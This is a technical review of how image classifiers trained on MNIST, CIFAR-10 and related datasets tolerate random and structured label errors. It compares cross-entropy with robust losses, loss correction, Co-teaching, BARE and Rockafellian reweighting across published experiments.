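Wrong labels do less damage when they belong to images unlike the ones the network has to classify. Rolnick and colleagues added three kinds of randomly labelled images to CIFAR-10 and trained a six-layer convolutional network on each mixture. Photographs from CIFAR-100, which show other classes of object, reduced accuracy about half as much as images from CIFAR-10 itself. White noise with the same mean and variance as CIFAR-10's pixels did not reduce accuracy at any noise level.

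A likely reason is that a network can treat white noise separately from photographs, so learning random labels for noise barely affects its predictions on real images, whereas a mislabelled photograph of a cat changes its response to other cats. Dilution with images from the same dataset is therefore close to a worst case for random labels. A collection from the web would probably contain both irrelevant pictures and mislabelled relevant ones.

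### The noisy loss and the effective batch size

The same paper offers an explanation for why training works at all when nearly every label is random. Take an image with true class y in a diluted training set with K classes. A label drawn for it is the guaranteed correct one with probability 1/(1 + α), and otherwise it is equally likely to be any class. The expected cross-entropy is therefore

−(1/(1 + α)) log p(y) − (α/(K(1 + α))) Σ log p(k),

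where p(k) is the network's probability for class k. Multiplying by 1 + α does not move the minimum, and it gives what Rolnick and colleagues call the noisy loss:

−log p(y) − (α/K) Σ log p(k).

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean labels. The second is smallest when all classes have equal probability, and its weight grows with α. On MNIST at α = 100, the sum is smallest when the true digit has a probability of 0.109 and each other digit has a probability of 0.099, so the most probable digit is still the correct one.

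The noise also weakens the signal that drives learning. In an untrained network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1, the slope of the loss with respect to the true digit's score is 0.9 with clean labels. At α = 100 its average is 0.9/101, or about 0.009. A batch of 128 then contains on average only 1.3 labels guaranteed to be correct, so noise shrinks the effective batch size. The gradients from the random labels point in many directions and roughly cancel out. Their sum grows only with the square root of the batch size, while the sum from the correct labels grows in proportion to it, so a batch four times as large doubles the ratio of signal to noise.

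Two experiments on MNIST support the idea that label noise reduces the effective batch size. A small convolutional network tolerated more noise as the batch size rose from 32 to 256. The team then imitated an infinitely large batch by training on clean data with the noisy loss, and accuracy did not fall as the noise level α rose. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate fell as noise increased, as expected if the effective batch were smaller.

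The paper's explanation for the flat curve is that noise reduces the size of the true slope without changing its direction. This is exact only while the network gives all classes equal probability. Later in training, the second term pulls the probabilities back towards equality, which lowers confidence but keeps the true class most probable. The noisy loss removes the randomness of batches, but it also treats all images of a class alike, so no image has its own wrong label to memorize. We would therefore also expect a flat curve if memorization were the main cause of lost accuracy.

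### MNIST sweeps that disagree

Zhu and colleagues ran a finer sweep in which wrong labels replaced correct ones. They trained five networks at each of 21 noise rates from 0 to 1, with the same settings throughout. Accuracy barely changed up to η = 0.7, where it averaged 96.6%. It was 91.3% at 0.8, 84.9% at 0.85 and 9.1% at 0.9, where the labels carry no information. The result at 0.85 is roughly what one would expect from the dilution experiments, but the result at 0.8 is lower than expected, perhaps because the learning rate stayed fixed.

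Beyond the threshold, accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing, to 0.14% at η = 0.95 and 0.04% at η = 1. When every label is wrong, images of a digit receive every label except the correct one, so the network learns not to predict the correct label.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had already reported this pattern. The accuracy of convolutional networks trained on MNIST with symmetric noise declined very slowly until the noise rate approached 90%.

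By contrast, the cross-entropy baseline in Zhou and colleagues' study of loss functions loses accuracy from the start and falls to 22.7% at η = 0.8. A more recent baseline, from Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues' *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025), falls between the two. That study also trained a four-layer convolutional network for 50 epochs, but with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. The other two studies used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the loss directly. Zhou and colleagues added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

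| | Zhu et al. | Zhou et al. | Kurucu et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 4-layer convolutional network | 4-layer convolutional network |
| Epochs | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Optimizer | SGD | SGD with momentum 0.9 | Adam |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy at η = 0 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy at η = 0.2 | 98.7% | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy at η = 0.4 | 98.3% | 74.0% | 84.4% |
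| Accuracy at η = 0.6 | 97.4% | 49.4% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy at η = 0.8 | 91.3% | 22.7% | 32.9% |

All three start at about 99% accuracy, so a noise-free test would not have revealed any difference. Random variation between runs is far too small to explain the gaps, since the standard deviation at η = 0.4 was below half a percentage point in all three studies.

### Memorization

*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) showed that standard networks can fit completely random labels, so their success on real data cannot be due to an inability to memorize. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzebski and colleagues, 2017) found that networks tend to learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones.

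The gradients of cross-entropy show why this order is natural. At η = 0.4, about 3,600 of the roughly 6,000 3s in MNIST have the right label, and each of the nine wrong labels appears on about 267. In an untrained network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1, each correct label pushes the score for 3 up by 0.9, and each wrong label pushes it down by 0.1. The total is 3,240 upwards against 240 downwards, so the network soon learns to recognise 3s.

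Once the network gives 3 a probability of 0.6 on all of these images, the two totals are equal, since 3,600 × 0.4 = 2,400 × 0.6. From this point on, the network can lower its training loss only by treating some 3s differently from others. Each mislabelled image still pushes up the score of its wrong label, and does so more strongly than a correctly labelled image pushes up the score of 3, with a slope of about 0.96 compared with 0.4.

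Priebe and colleagues quote a 2020 study by Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues that observed the same sequence in real training runs, with correctly labelled examples dominating the updates early on and wrongly labelled ones taking over later. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved in 2020 that a network with one hidden layer resists label noise if training stops early enough, but their guarantee holds only for noise rates up to 1/(4(K − 1)) for K classes, which is 2.8% for ten classes.

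Priebe and colleagues raised the limit to the full threshold of (K − 1)/K for symmetric noise with a different argument, which assumes that the network's probabilities converge to the true frequencies of the noisy labels as the training set grows. The network's most probable class is then the right one, and no special defence is necessary. A network that has memorized its training set violates this assumption, because it gives each recorded label a probability near 1 instead of estimating how common that label is among similar images. Priebe and colleagues cite proofs that even very large networks can satisfy the assumption, but only with suitable starting values, step sizes and numbers of iterations. They did not enforce the assumption in their own experiments.

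*Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) calculates how much full memorization lowers test accuracy. Suppose a network's predictions on new images contain the same kinds of error, at the same rates, as its training labels. With noise rate η and K classes, its accuracy on clean test labels is then 1 − η. On test labels with the same noise, its accuracy is (1 − η)² + η²/(K − 1), the probability that the prediction and the label are both right or both name the same wrong class. The paper reports that this relation perfectly fits a curve that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had measured. The relation can also be used to estimate an unknown noise rate from a network's test accuracy.

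### How much of the gap memorization explains

Cross-entropy's strong push towards fitting every recorded label probably explains Zhou and colleagues' 74% accuracy at η = 0.4. A shortage of correct labels cannot explain it. Their training set was equivalent to one with 33,000 guaranteed correct labels and fewer than one random label for each, whereas in the dilution experiments 2,000 correct labels were enough for 90% accuracy even with ten random labels for each. The network and the length of training could also work at this noise level, since the same set-up reached 98.9% with one of the paper's noise-tolerant losses.

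A simple calculation suggests how few labels each prediction depended on. Imagine a classifier that takes a vote among the three training images most similar to the test image, all of them showing the right digit, and breaks ties at random. Its accuracy would be

(1 − η)³ + 3(1 − η)²η + (8/9)(1 − η)η².

The first two terms are the probability that at least two of the three labels are right, and the last is the share of ties that it wins. The table compares this with the measured values and with a classifier that copies a single label.

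| Noise rate | Copying one label | Vote among three | Zhou et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 60% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| 60% | 40% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| 80% | 20% | 21.8% | 22.7% |

The accuracies predicted by the vote are within 1.5 percentage points of the measured ones at every noise rate. Some of that agreement may be luck, and a network does not actually take votes, but the measured accuracies are about what we would expect if each prediction depended on a handful of nearby labels. On CIFAR-10, where Zhou and colleagues used a larger network and 120 epochs, cross-entropy scored 74.7%, 58.3%, 38.7% and 19.6%. Those scores are close to what copying a single label would give, especially since the network was only 90.5% accurate without noise.

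The sweep by Zhu and colleagues stopped much earlier in this process. Their ten epochs with batches of 64 amount to about 9,400 updates, compared with about 23,500 in Zhou and colleagues' 50 epochs with batches of 128. Zhou and colleagues also used momentum of 0.9, which makes each step's total effect about ten times as large, and a falling learning rate, which halves the average step. Zhu and colleagues' description does not mention momentum. If they used none, Zhou and colleagues' network had roughly twelve times as much training, measured by the sum of its step sizes.

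CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhu and colleagues provide a further check because they limited the network's ability to memorize instead of its training time. They trained only a linear classifier on image features from DINOv2, a large network that had learned from photographs without labels. The classifier scored 99.1% at η = 0.4 and 95.5% at 0.8, but only 10.1% at 0.9. A large network trained end to end on the noisy labels lost accuracy steadily.

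Memorization is therefore probably the main reason for the gap, but how much of the gap it explains is unknown. The two MNIST studies differ in architecture, batch size, momentum, learning-rate schedule and number of epochs, and neither reports how many wrong training labels its networks had fitted. The optimizer and its settings clearly matter, since Kurucu and colleagues trained the same kind of network for the same 50 epochs as Zhou and colleagues, but their accuracy was 10 points higher at η = 0.4 and 17 points higher at 0.6. Settling the question would require training one network for 50 epochs and recording its clean test accuracy and its agreement with the wrong labels after every epoch.

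### A longer run from 2026, and EMNIST

Even longer training brings accuracy closer to what copying a single noisy label would give. Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units on MNIST for 250 epochs, at noise rates from 10% to 50%. They report a steady and substantial decline in accuracy for cross-entropy. They also tested a family of losses that has cross-entropy as a limiting case. With the loss closest to cross-entropy, accuracy was 87%, 76%, 66%, 59% and 52% as the noise rate rose in steps of ten points. Copying would give 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. This network was not convolutional, so the number of epochs may not be the only reason for the closer match.

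No published experiment appears to test ordinary training on EMNIST across a range of symmetric noise rates. The nearest one, in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), trains a linear classifier that reaches only 28% accuracy on EMNIST, then, with probability η, replaces each training label with that classifier's prediction. The classifier is wrong 72% of the time, so the true noise rate is 0.72η. Because its errors depend on the image, the results cannot substitute for tests under symmetric noise.

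EMNIST Balanced would be a good dataset for distinguishing a network that pools labels from one that relies on three nearby labels. At η = 0.8, a network that pools labels would identify the correct class much more easily than on MNIST, because the errors are divided among 46 wrong classes instead of nine. A network that relies on three nearby labels would gain almost nothing from the extra classes. The same voting formula gives an accuracy of 22.9% with 47 classes and 21.8% with ten, before counting the errors the network would make on clean data.

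## Comparing training methods built to resist label errors

Cross-entropy gives the most influence to images whose recorded labels the network assigns the lowest probability, and in noisy data many of those labels are wrong. Most methods for resisting label noise reduce this influence by changing the loss, modelling the errors, or leaving out or down-weighting suspicious examples. All of them have trouble distinguishing mislabelled images from hard ones, because an untidy 4 with the right label can have as high a loss as a 9 mislabelled as a 4.

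On MNIST, several of these methods keep accuracy above 90% at noise rates where ordinary training loses at least a quarter of its accuracy. The ranking changes on other datasets. MAE is one of the most robust losses on MNIST, but in one study a network trained with it learned nothing on CIFAR-10.

### A loss between cross-entropy and absolute error

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalized cross-entropy (GCE) in 2018. Its formula is

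(1 − u^q)/q,

where u is the network's probability for the recorded label and q is a number between 0 and 1 that the experimenter chooses. As q approaches 0, the formula approaches −log u, which is cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1 − u, which is half of MAE. Zhou and colleagues used q = 0.7, at which a single label can add at most 1.43 to the loss.

The slope of GCE with respect to the labelled class's score is u^q times the slope of cross-entropy. GCE therefore acts like cross-entropy with a weight of u^q on each example:

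| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | GCE, q = 0.5 | GCE, q = 0.7 | GCE, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

At q = 0.7, a wrong label to which the network assigns a probability of 1% has only 4% of its usual influence. Training also starts more slowly, because an untrained network assigns every digit a probability of about 10%, so correct labels initially have only a fifth of their usual influence.

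For q below 1, GCE lacks the exact guarantee that symmetric losses have, but it still favours the right class. With unlimited data, minimising GCE makes the network's probabilities proportional to the label frequencies raised to the power 1/(1 − q). At η = 0.8 on MNIST, moving from cross-entropy to GCE with q = 0.7 raises the true digit's probability from 0.2 to 0.62, and the ratio of that probability to each wrong digit's from 2.25 to about 15.

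### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

Patrini and colleagues, who introduced the digit flips, also proposed loss correction. Their forward version leaves the network's output alone and changes what the loss compares with the label. The network first computes a probability p(i) for each true class i. The transition matrix T then converts these into probabilities for the recorded label, and the loss for a recorded label j is

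−log Σ T(i, j) p(i),

where the sum runs over all true classes i.

With N = 0.3, the flips relabel 30% of the 2s as 7s and 30% of the 7s as 1s. If an image of a 2 has the label 7, and the network gives a probability of 0.98 to 2 and 0.01 each to 1 and 7, the ordinary cross-entropy is 4.6. The corrected probability of the label 7 is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.301, so the corrected loss is only 1.2. Training on this image now does little to change the network's prediction, because the matrix already accounts for 2s with the label 7.

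Loss correction uses the matrix, so it can recover the true classes even beyond the noise threshold, where a robust loss such as MAE would learn the wrong ones. It cannot do this if two rows of the matrix are identical. At N = 0.5, for example, 5s and 6s are both labeled 5 half the time and 6 half the time, so no correction can tell the two digits apart.

Under symmetric noise, the correction works much like a robust loss. At η = 0.8 on MNIST, it gives a label to which the network assigns probability u a weight of 0.111u/(0.089 + 0.111u) relative to cross-entropy. The weight is about 0.53 at u = 0.9 and 0.012 at u = 0.01. If we treat the noise as redrawing some labels at random, the weight is the network's estimate of the probability that the label was not redrawn.

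The backward version multiplies the losses for all possible labels by the inverse of the matrix. The expected value of the corrected loss equals the clean loss, but the correction can make training erratic. At η = 0.8 on MNIST, the loss for the recorded label has a weight of 8.2, and the loss for every other label has a weight of −0.8.

If the matrix of label-error probabilities is unknown, Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they find the image the network most confidently assigns to it and use the network's probabilities for that image as the class's row in the matrix. This works only if the network has not memorized its training labels, because memorization would make the estimated error rates close to zero.

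### Selecting low-loss examples

Co-teaching, which Han, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2018, relies on networks learning common patterns before individual errors. It trains two networks side by side. For each batch:

1. Both networks compute the loss of every example.
2. Each network picks the examples with the lowest losses.
3. Each network updates its parameters on the examples that the other one picked.

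The share of each batch that the networks keep starts at 100% and falls to 1 − η over the first epochs. At η = 0.5 and a batch size of 128, each network eventually learns from 64 examples per batch. Each network trains on examples chosen by the other, because a network that chose its own would keep reinforcing its early mistakes. The two networks start from different values, so their mistakes partly differ.

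*Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (Patel and Sastry, 2021) replaced the known noise rate with statistics from each batch. Its method, BARE ("batch reweighting"), needs only one network. BARE groups the images in a batch by recorded label and, for each group, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the probabilities the network assigns to that label. It then keeps the images whose probability is at least μ + κσ, with κ = 1 by default.

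Suppose 13 images in a batch have the label 3. The network assigns that label a probability of 0.95 for each of the four images that really are 3s and 0.02 for each of the other nine. The cut-off is the mean (0.31) plus the standard deviation (0.43), or 0.74, so only the four real 3s pass. The cut-off adjusts automatically as the network improves, and it can differ from class to class.

With κ = 1, BARE's published rule should discard at least half of nearly every class, even when most of the labels are right. This is because no more than half of a set of numbers can lie one standard deviation or more above their mean, unless they are all equal. Yet Patel and Sastry report that BARE kept about 80% of the examples in a CIFAR-10 test in which about 80% of the labels were correct. Either the code differs from the formula or many probabilities had become exactly equal, so anyone reproducing the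 method should check how many examples it selects.

### Reweighting by Rockafellian relaxation

Rockafellian relaxation, named after the mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, treats the weights of the examples as unknowns to optimize along with the network. Ordinary training gives each of N examples a weight of 1/N. Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*, minimize

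Σ w(i) L(i) + (γ/2) Σ |w(i) − 1/N|

over both the network's parameters and the weights w(i), which must be non-negative and add up to 1. L(i) is the loss of example i, and γ sets the price of changing the weights.

For a fixed network, moving a small amount of weight from one example to the example with the lowest loss reduces the weighted loss by that amount times the difference between their losses. It also adds a penalty of γ times that amount, because two weights change and each change is penalized at a rate of γ/2. The move therefore helps only if the losses differ by more than γ. The best weights are zero for every example whose loss is more than γ above the minimum and 1/N for the rest, except that the example with the lowest loss also receives all the weight removed from the others.

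The algorithm trains the network for several epochs with fixed example weights, computes the best weights for the new losses, moves the old weights part of the way towards them, and repeats. An example can regain its weight if its loss falls later.

Royset, Chen and Eckstrand (2023), in *Rockafellian Relaxation and Stochastic Optimization under Perturbations*, tested an early version on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2. They gave wrong labels to 65% of the 18,623 training images, leaving 6,519 correctly labelled. Their network had three hidden layers of 320, 320 and 200 units. They trained it for 500 epochs, updating the weights every ten epochs and moving them halfway each time. Their penalty corresponds to γ = 0.8, so once the lowest loss was near zero, the method began to discard any image whose recorded label had a probability below about 45%.

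Accuracy on clean test images levelled off at about 72%. This may look poor next to other results at similar noise rates because the noise threshold with three classes is only 66.7%. Each digit had about 2,170 correct labels and 2,020 of each wrong one. Such noise leaves only 2.5% of the signal, the same as η = 0.878 with ten classes. Guessing would score 33%, and copying a single label would score 35%. The team chose the step size and the penalty after pilot runs with 12 pairs of values, so the result may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy.

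The 2024 version can set γ automatically from an estimate of the noise rate, so that the method discards roughly that share of the examples. In the ICLR paper *Enhancing Learning with Noisy Labels via Rockafellian Relaxation*, Chen, Chern and colleagues (2026) present the method as a wrapper that modifies the training loss of other methods. They report that it can raise accuracy on image and text tasks, with artificial and human labelling errors.

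### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What the experimenter must supply |
|---|---|
| GCE | The setting q |
| Loss correction | The transition matrix, or a way to estimate it |
| Co-teaching | The noise rate, and computing time for a second network |
| BARE | Nothing about the noise; κ = 1 by default |
| Rockafellian relaxation | The price γ and a step size, or an estimate of the noise rate |

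None of these methods requires clean training examples, but two competing methods in Patel and Sastry's study, which learn a weight for each example, used 1,000 images with clean labels. The best values of settings such as q and γ depend on the noise, though the settings don't describe it directly, and experimenters often use clean data to choose them.

Methods that rely on the noise rate can lose accuracy when they are given the wrong one. If the true rate is 70% and Co-teaching assumes 50%, each network keeps half of the examples although only 30% have correct labels, so at least two fifths of the examples it learns from are mislabelled. Patel and Sastry tested this case on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell for Co-teaching and two other such methods.

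Overestimating the noise can also lower accuracy. Jana and Ghosh tested trimmed cross-entropy, which ignores a fixed percentage of examples, those with the highest losses. When it ignored 20% of examples, accuracy on MNIST was 95.0% at η = 0.1 and 94.6% at η = 0.2, but only 86.7% with clean labels, because trimming then removed unusual handwriting instead of wrong labels.

### Sweeps on MNIST

Zhou and colleagues ran the broadest of the earlier sweeps, training every loss in the same way as their cross-entropy baseline and averaging results over three runs. The table shows accuracy on clean test data after training with symmetric label noise.

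| Loss | η = 0 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.6 | η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCE | 99.3% | 98.9% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 34.0% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) | 99.2% | 98.9% | 97.4% | 88.8% | 48.8% |
| Normalized cross-entropy (NCE) | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 97.7% | 93.8% |
| NCE plus reverse cross-entropy (RCE) | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 95.6% | 74.0% |
| Asymmetric unhinged loss (AUL) | 99.1% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 96.7% |

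RCE is a constant multiple of MAE. SCE adds RCE to ordinary cross-entropy. NCE divides the cross-entropy for the recorded label by the sum of the cross-entropies for all possible labels, which makes it a symmetric loss. AUL is one of Zhou and colleagues' asymmetric losses.

At η = 0.4, every loss in the table beats ordinary cross-entropy by more than 20 percentage points. These losses differ widely from each other only at 0.6 and 0.8, so a study that stopped at 0.4 would have found them nearly equal. The combination of NCE and RCE is also symmetric, since both parts are, but it falls to 74% at η = 0.8 despite the theoretical guarantee for symmetric losses.

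Patel and Sastry used a smaller network, with one hidden layer of 256 units, and trained it for 200 epochs on 80% of the training images. Over five runs, BARE averaged 96.7% at η = 0.1 and then 96.4%, 95.9%, 95.2%, 94.4%, 93.4% and 91.6% as the noise rate rose in steps of ten points to 0.7. They compared it with other methods at selected noise rates:

| Method | MNIST, η = 0.5 | MNIST, η = 0.7 | CIFAR-10, η = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, η = 0.7 |
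|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 74.3% | 61.2% | 54.8% | 23.5% |
| Co-teaching | 90.8% | 87.2% | 71.7% | 59.0% |
| Co-teaching+ | 93.2% | 87.3% | 60.1% | 37.7% |
| BARE | 94.4% | 91.6% | 75.9% | 59.5% |

Co-teaching+ is a variant in which the two networks learn only from examples on which they disagree. BARE clearly led on MNIST, and its lead grew with longer training. After 500 epochs at η = 0.7, Co-teaching had dropped to 84.7%, while BARE still scored 91.5%. BARE was also faster than Co-teaching, taking 311 seconds for 200 epochs compared with 505, though cross-entropy took only 229. Co-teaching did better under the digit flips with N = 0.45, scoring 95.2% to BARE's 94.1%.

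Jana and Ghosh's sweep from March 2026 suggests that a simple loss can do as well. They pooled all 70,000 MNIST images, split them into seven parts and trained seven networks, testing each on a different part. MAE's accuracy fell only from 97.5% at η = 0.1 to 95.9% at 0.5, while GCE with q = 0.7 fell from 97.6% to 95.1%. Their own family of losses, rSDNet, fell from 97.6% to 94.5% with its two settings at β = 0.05 and λ = −0.8. MAE was the best loss they tested at η = 0.5. Its 95.9% is also higher than BARE's 94.4% at the same noise rate, but the two studies used different networks and amounts of training data, and neither tested both methods.

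In August 2026, Majumdar and colleagues compared nine losses using a small Transformer, a type of network that splits each image into patches and learns how they relate. They trained it for 30 epochs at noise rates up to 40%. GCE and a loss they call SDIV, from the rSDNet family, tolerated noise best on MNIST.

None of these four comparisons includes loss correction on MNIST, so they cannot show how much a known transition matrix is worth there.

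### Whether the ranking holds on other datasets

Zhou and colleagues' results at η = 0.4 show how much the order can change:

| Loss | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 74.0% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| GCE | 97.2% | 82.7% | 56.1% |
| SCE | 97.4% | 79.7% | 36.0% |
| NCE | 98.3% | 69.5% | 19.5% |
| NCE plus RCE | 98.5% | 85.8% | 58.5% |

NCE is slightly ahead of GCE on MNIST, but 13 points behind it on CIFAR-10 and 37 points behind on CIFAR-100. NCE falls behind because it fits difficult data poorly, a weakness that hardly shows on MNIST because the dataset is so easy. Even with clean labels, NCE reaches only 75.7% on CIFAR-10 and 30.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.6% and 63.1% for GCE. Different settings cannot explain the change across datasets, since GCE used q = 0.7 throughout and NCE has no hyperparameters.

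For some other losses, the comparison across datasets is less direct because Zhou and colleagues changed the settings. AUL, for instance, has a different shape on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. They recommend settings that favour robustness for simple datasets and settings that favour fitting for complicated ones, so settings that work well on MNIST may work badly on other datasets.

The ranking of sample-selection methods also depends on the dataset. Co-teaching+ beats Co-teaching on MNIST at η = 0.5 but trails it by 12 to 21 points on CIFAR-10. Patel and Sastry observed that after a few epochs Co-teaching+ selects only about 3,000 examples per epoch, many of them probably mislabelled. BARE leads on both datasets, although its lead on CIFAR-10 at η = 0.7 is smaller than the variation between runs. At the same noise rate, lowering BARE's setting κ from 1 to 0 made no real difference on MNIST, where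 accuracy was 92.1%, but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 60% to 42%.

Majumdar and colleagues also used two sets of small medical images, DermaMNIST (skin lesions) and PathMNIST (colon tissue), which have little in common with MNIST despite their names. GCE, one of the two most robust losses on MNIST, failed on DermaMNIST even without noise. Its accuracy was 66.9%, about what a network gets by always predicting the most common class. On PathMNIST, accuracy barely fell with most losses up to 40% noise, so the results hardly distinguish them.

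With clean labels, SDIV had the highest accuracy on both medical datasets (73.3% and 84.1%), but it led by at most half a percentage point. Each figure is the highest test accuracy among 17 settings, and on PathMNIST those settings ranged from 77.9% to 84.1%, so such a small lead is not evidence that SDIV is better.

Jana and Ghosh's rSDNet tables happen to list the same loss twice, which helps show how much such differences mean. When β = 0, the rSDNet loss is the same as GCE with q = −λ, apart from a constant factor that hardly affects the Adam optimizer. On MNIST at η = 0.5, the duplicates agree closely, with 95.0% and 95.1% for q = 0.7. On CIFAR-10 at η = 0.1, they scored 45.2% and 55.3%. This ten-point gap suggests that rankings on CIFAR-10 can be due to chance, at least for losses close to MAE.

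### What to expect on EMNIST

The comparisons by Zhou, Patel, Jana, Majumdar and their co-authors contain no EMNIST results, but the formulas suggest where EMNIST's larger number of classes would cause trouble.

BARE would need larger batches on EMNIST Balanced, where a batch of 128 contains, on average, fewer than three images per recorded label. About 6% of images would be the only one in the batch with their label, and such an image always passes because the cut-off equals its own probability. Another 18% would come in pairs, where the cut-off equals the higher of the two probabilities, so one image passes even if both labels are wrong. Patel and Sastry suggest building each batch from only a few classes. They got a small improvement over cross-entropy with batches of 128 on a set of food photographs with 101 classes, but they started from a network already trained on other photographs.

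GCE with q = 0.7 would start more slowly because an untrained network's weight on each label would be 0.07 instead of 0.20. Loss correction would need a 47-by-47 matrix, and it would be difficult to estimate more than 2,000 probabilities from 2,400 images per class unless most were known to be zero.

### Why absolute error fails on CIFAR-10

In Jana and Ghosh's study, MAE scored between 9.9% and 10.1% on CIFAR-10 at every noise rate, including zero, while cross-entropy reached 67.8% with clean labels. Label noise therefore doesn't explain MAE's low scores, and neither does the number of classes, since MNIST also has ten.

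Jana and Ghosh attribute the failure to unstable optimization on complex data. MAE's slow start alone seems unlikely to explain it, because the networks trained for 250 epochs with Adam, which largely compensates for uniformly small gradients. Symmetry is not the cause either. α-MAE's success on CIFAR-100 suggested this, and the symmetric combination of NCE and RCE reached 90.9% on clean CIFAR-10 in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

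A more specific explanation is that the network gets stuck giving the same answer for every image. If it puts all its probability on one class, the slope of MAE is zero for every image, whether or not the label matches, and training stops. Little prevents the network from drifting into this state, because when the classes are equally common, any fixed output has the same average MAE (1.8 with ten classes). Always naming one class therefore has the same average loss as spreading the probability evenly. With cross-entropy, the average loss grows without limit as the network puts all its probability on one class for every image.

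GCE can be used to test this idea because the extra loss from always giving the same answer shrinks steadily as q approaches 1. The table combines Jana and Ghosh's results for GCE with those for the equivalent member of their own family of losses at q = 0.8. The last row is MAE.

| q | Extra loss for always naming one class | MNIST, η = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 73.0% | 66.3% |
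| 0.7 | 0.14 | 95.1% | 55.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 95.4% | 19.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 95.9% | 10.0% |

The results follow the predicted order. As q rises, robustness on MNIST improves and accuracy on CIFAR-10 collapses. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over six networks, and they appear to combine networks that trained successfully with networks that failed completely. Five networks at 65% and one at 10% would average 55.8%, and one at 66% and five at 10% would average 19.3%. Jana and Ghosh do not report results for individual networks, so this is a guess, but it would also explain why accuracy at q = 0.8 rises from 19.4% with clean labels to 36.7% at η = 0.1, then falls to 26.8% at η = 0.2.

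Majumdar and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. On DermaMNIST, where one class makes up about two thirds of the images, training with MAE gave an accuracy exactly equal to that class's share. When classes are unequal, always predicting the most common one gives the lowest average MAE of any fixed output, so a stuck network should end up doing that. On PathMNIST, accuracy with MAE fell from 78.5% to 48.8% at η = 0.1 and then partly recovered as the noise increased, which would not happen if noise simply made learning harder.

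Their Transformer also seems to have got stuck with MAE on MNIST, since they list no accuracy for it and say that methods missing from their noise plots gave constant predictions. MAE's excellent results on MNIST therefore depend on the network as well as the dataset. Researchers who report such results from a sweep should also report how many training runs failed.

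## Label errors that follow a pattern

Two training sets can have the same noise rate and still differ in which images are mislabeled and what labels those images get. Several experiments hold the noise rate roughly fixed and vary this pattern. Accuracy barely changes in some experiments and collapses in others.

### Wrong labels that favour one class

Rolnick and colleagues diluted MNIST with 20 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one (α = 20) and trained a four-layer convolutional network. Each image then appears 21 times, on average three times with its correct label and twice with each of the nine wrong ones. The team gradually shifted the wrong labels towards particular digits, using a parameter δ to set the strength of the shift. It ranges from 0, where the wrong labels are spread evenly, to 1, where the most common wrong label is as frequent as the correct one and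 the others become rarer in even steps.

The researchers tried three orders for the wrong digits: most easily confused first, least easily confused first, and random. They trained the network repeatedly on a small part of MNIST and looked at its mistakes to find out which digits it confuses.

Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until δ was nearly 1. The order made little difference, although a bias towards random digits lowered accuracy slightly more than a bias towards similar ones. The threshold argument predicts this result. At δ = 0.9, the correct label outnumbers the most common wrong label by only 0.1 labels per image. Over the 6,000 or so images of a digit, that margin adds up to 600 labels, while random variation is typically about 170. The margin disappears only at δ = 1. Throughout, the label errors depended on the digit but not on the handwriting.

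### Errors that cluster on similar images

Suppose 20% of the 4s in a training set are labeled 9. If the errors are random, about 80% of the 4s in every style still have the right label, and a network that combines the labels of similar images classifies 4s correctly. If the errors all fall on the 20% of 4s whose tops nearly close, no 4 of that style has the right label, so the network learns to classify them as 9s and its accuracy on 4s falls to about 80%. Both cases have the same noise rate and transition matrix.

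Drory, Avidan and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (2018). With 20% of the labels changed at random, a convolutional network reached about 100% accuracy. When the mislabeled 20% instead consisted of whole groups of similar images, with a single wrong label for each group, accuracy was about 80%.

They explain the difference by comparing the network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test image the most common label among the most similar training images. The network's probabilities came close to the mix of labels in the image's neighbourhood. For example, with 30% of CIFAR-10 labels redrawn from all ten classes, the correct class should get a probability of 0.73 and every other class 0.03. Random errors rarely outnumber the correct labels in a neighbourhood, but clustered errors fill some neighbourhoods completely.

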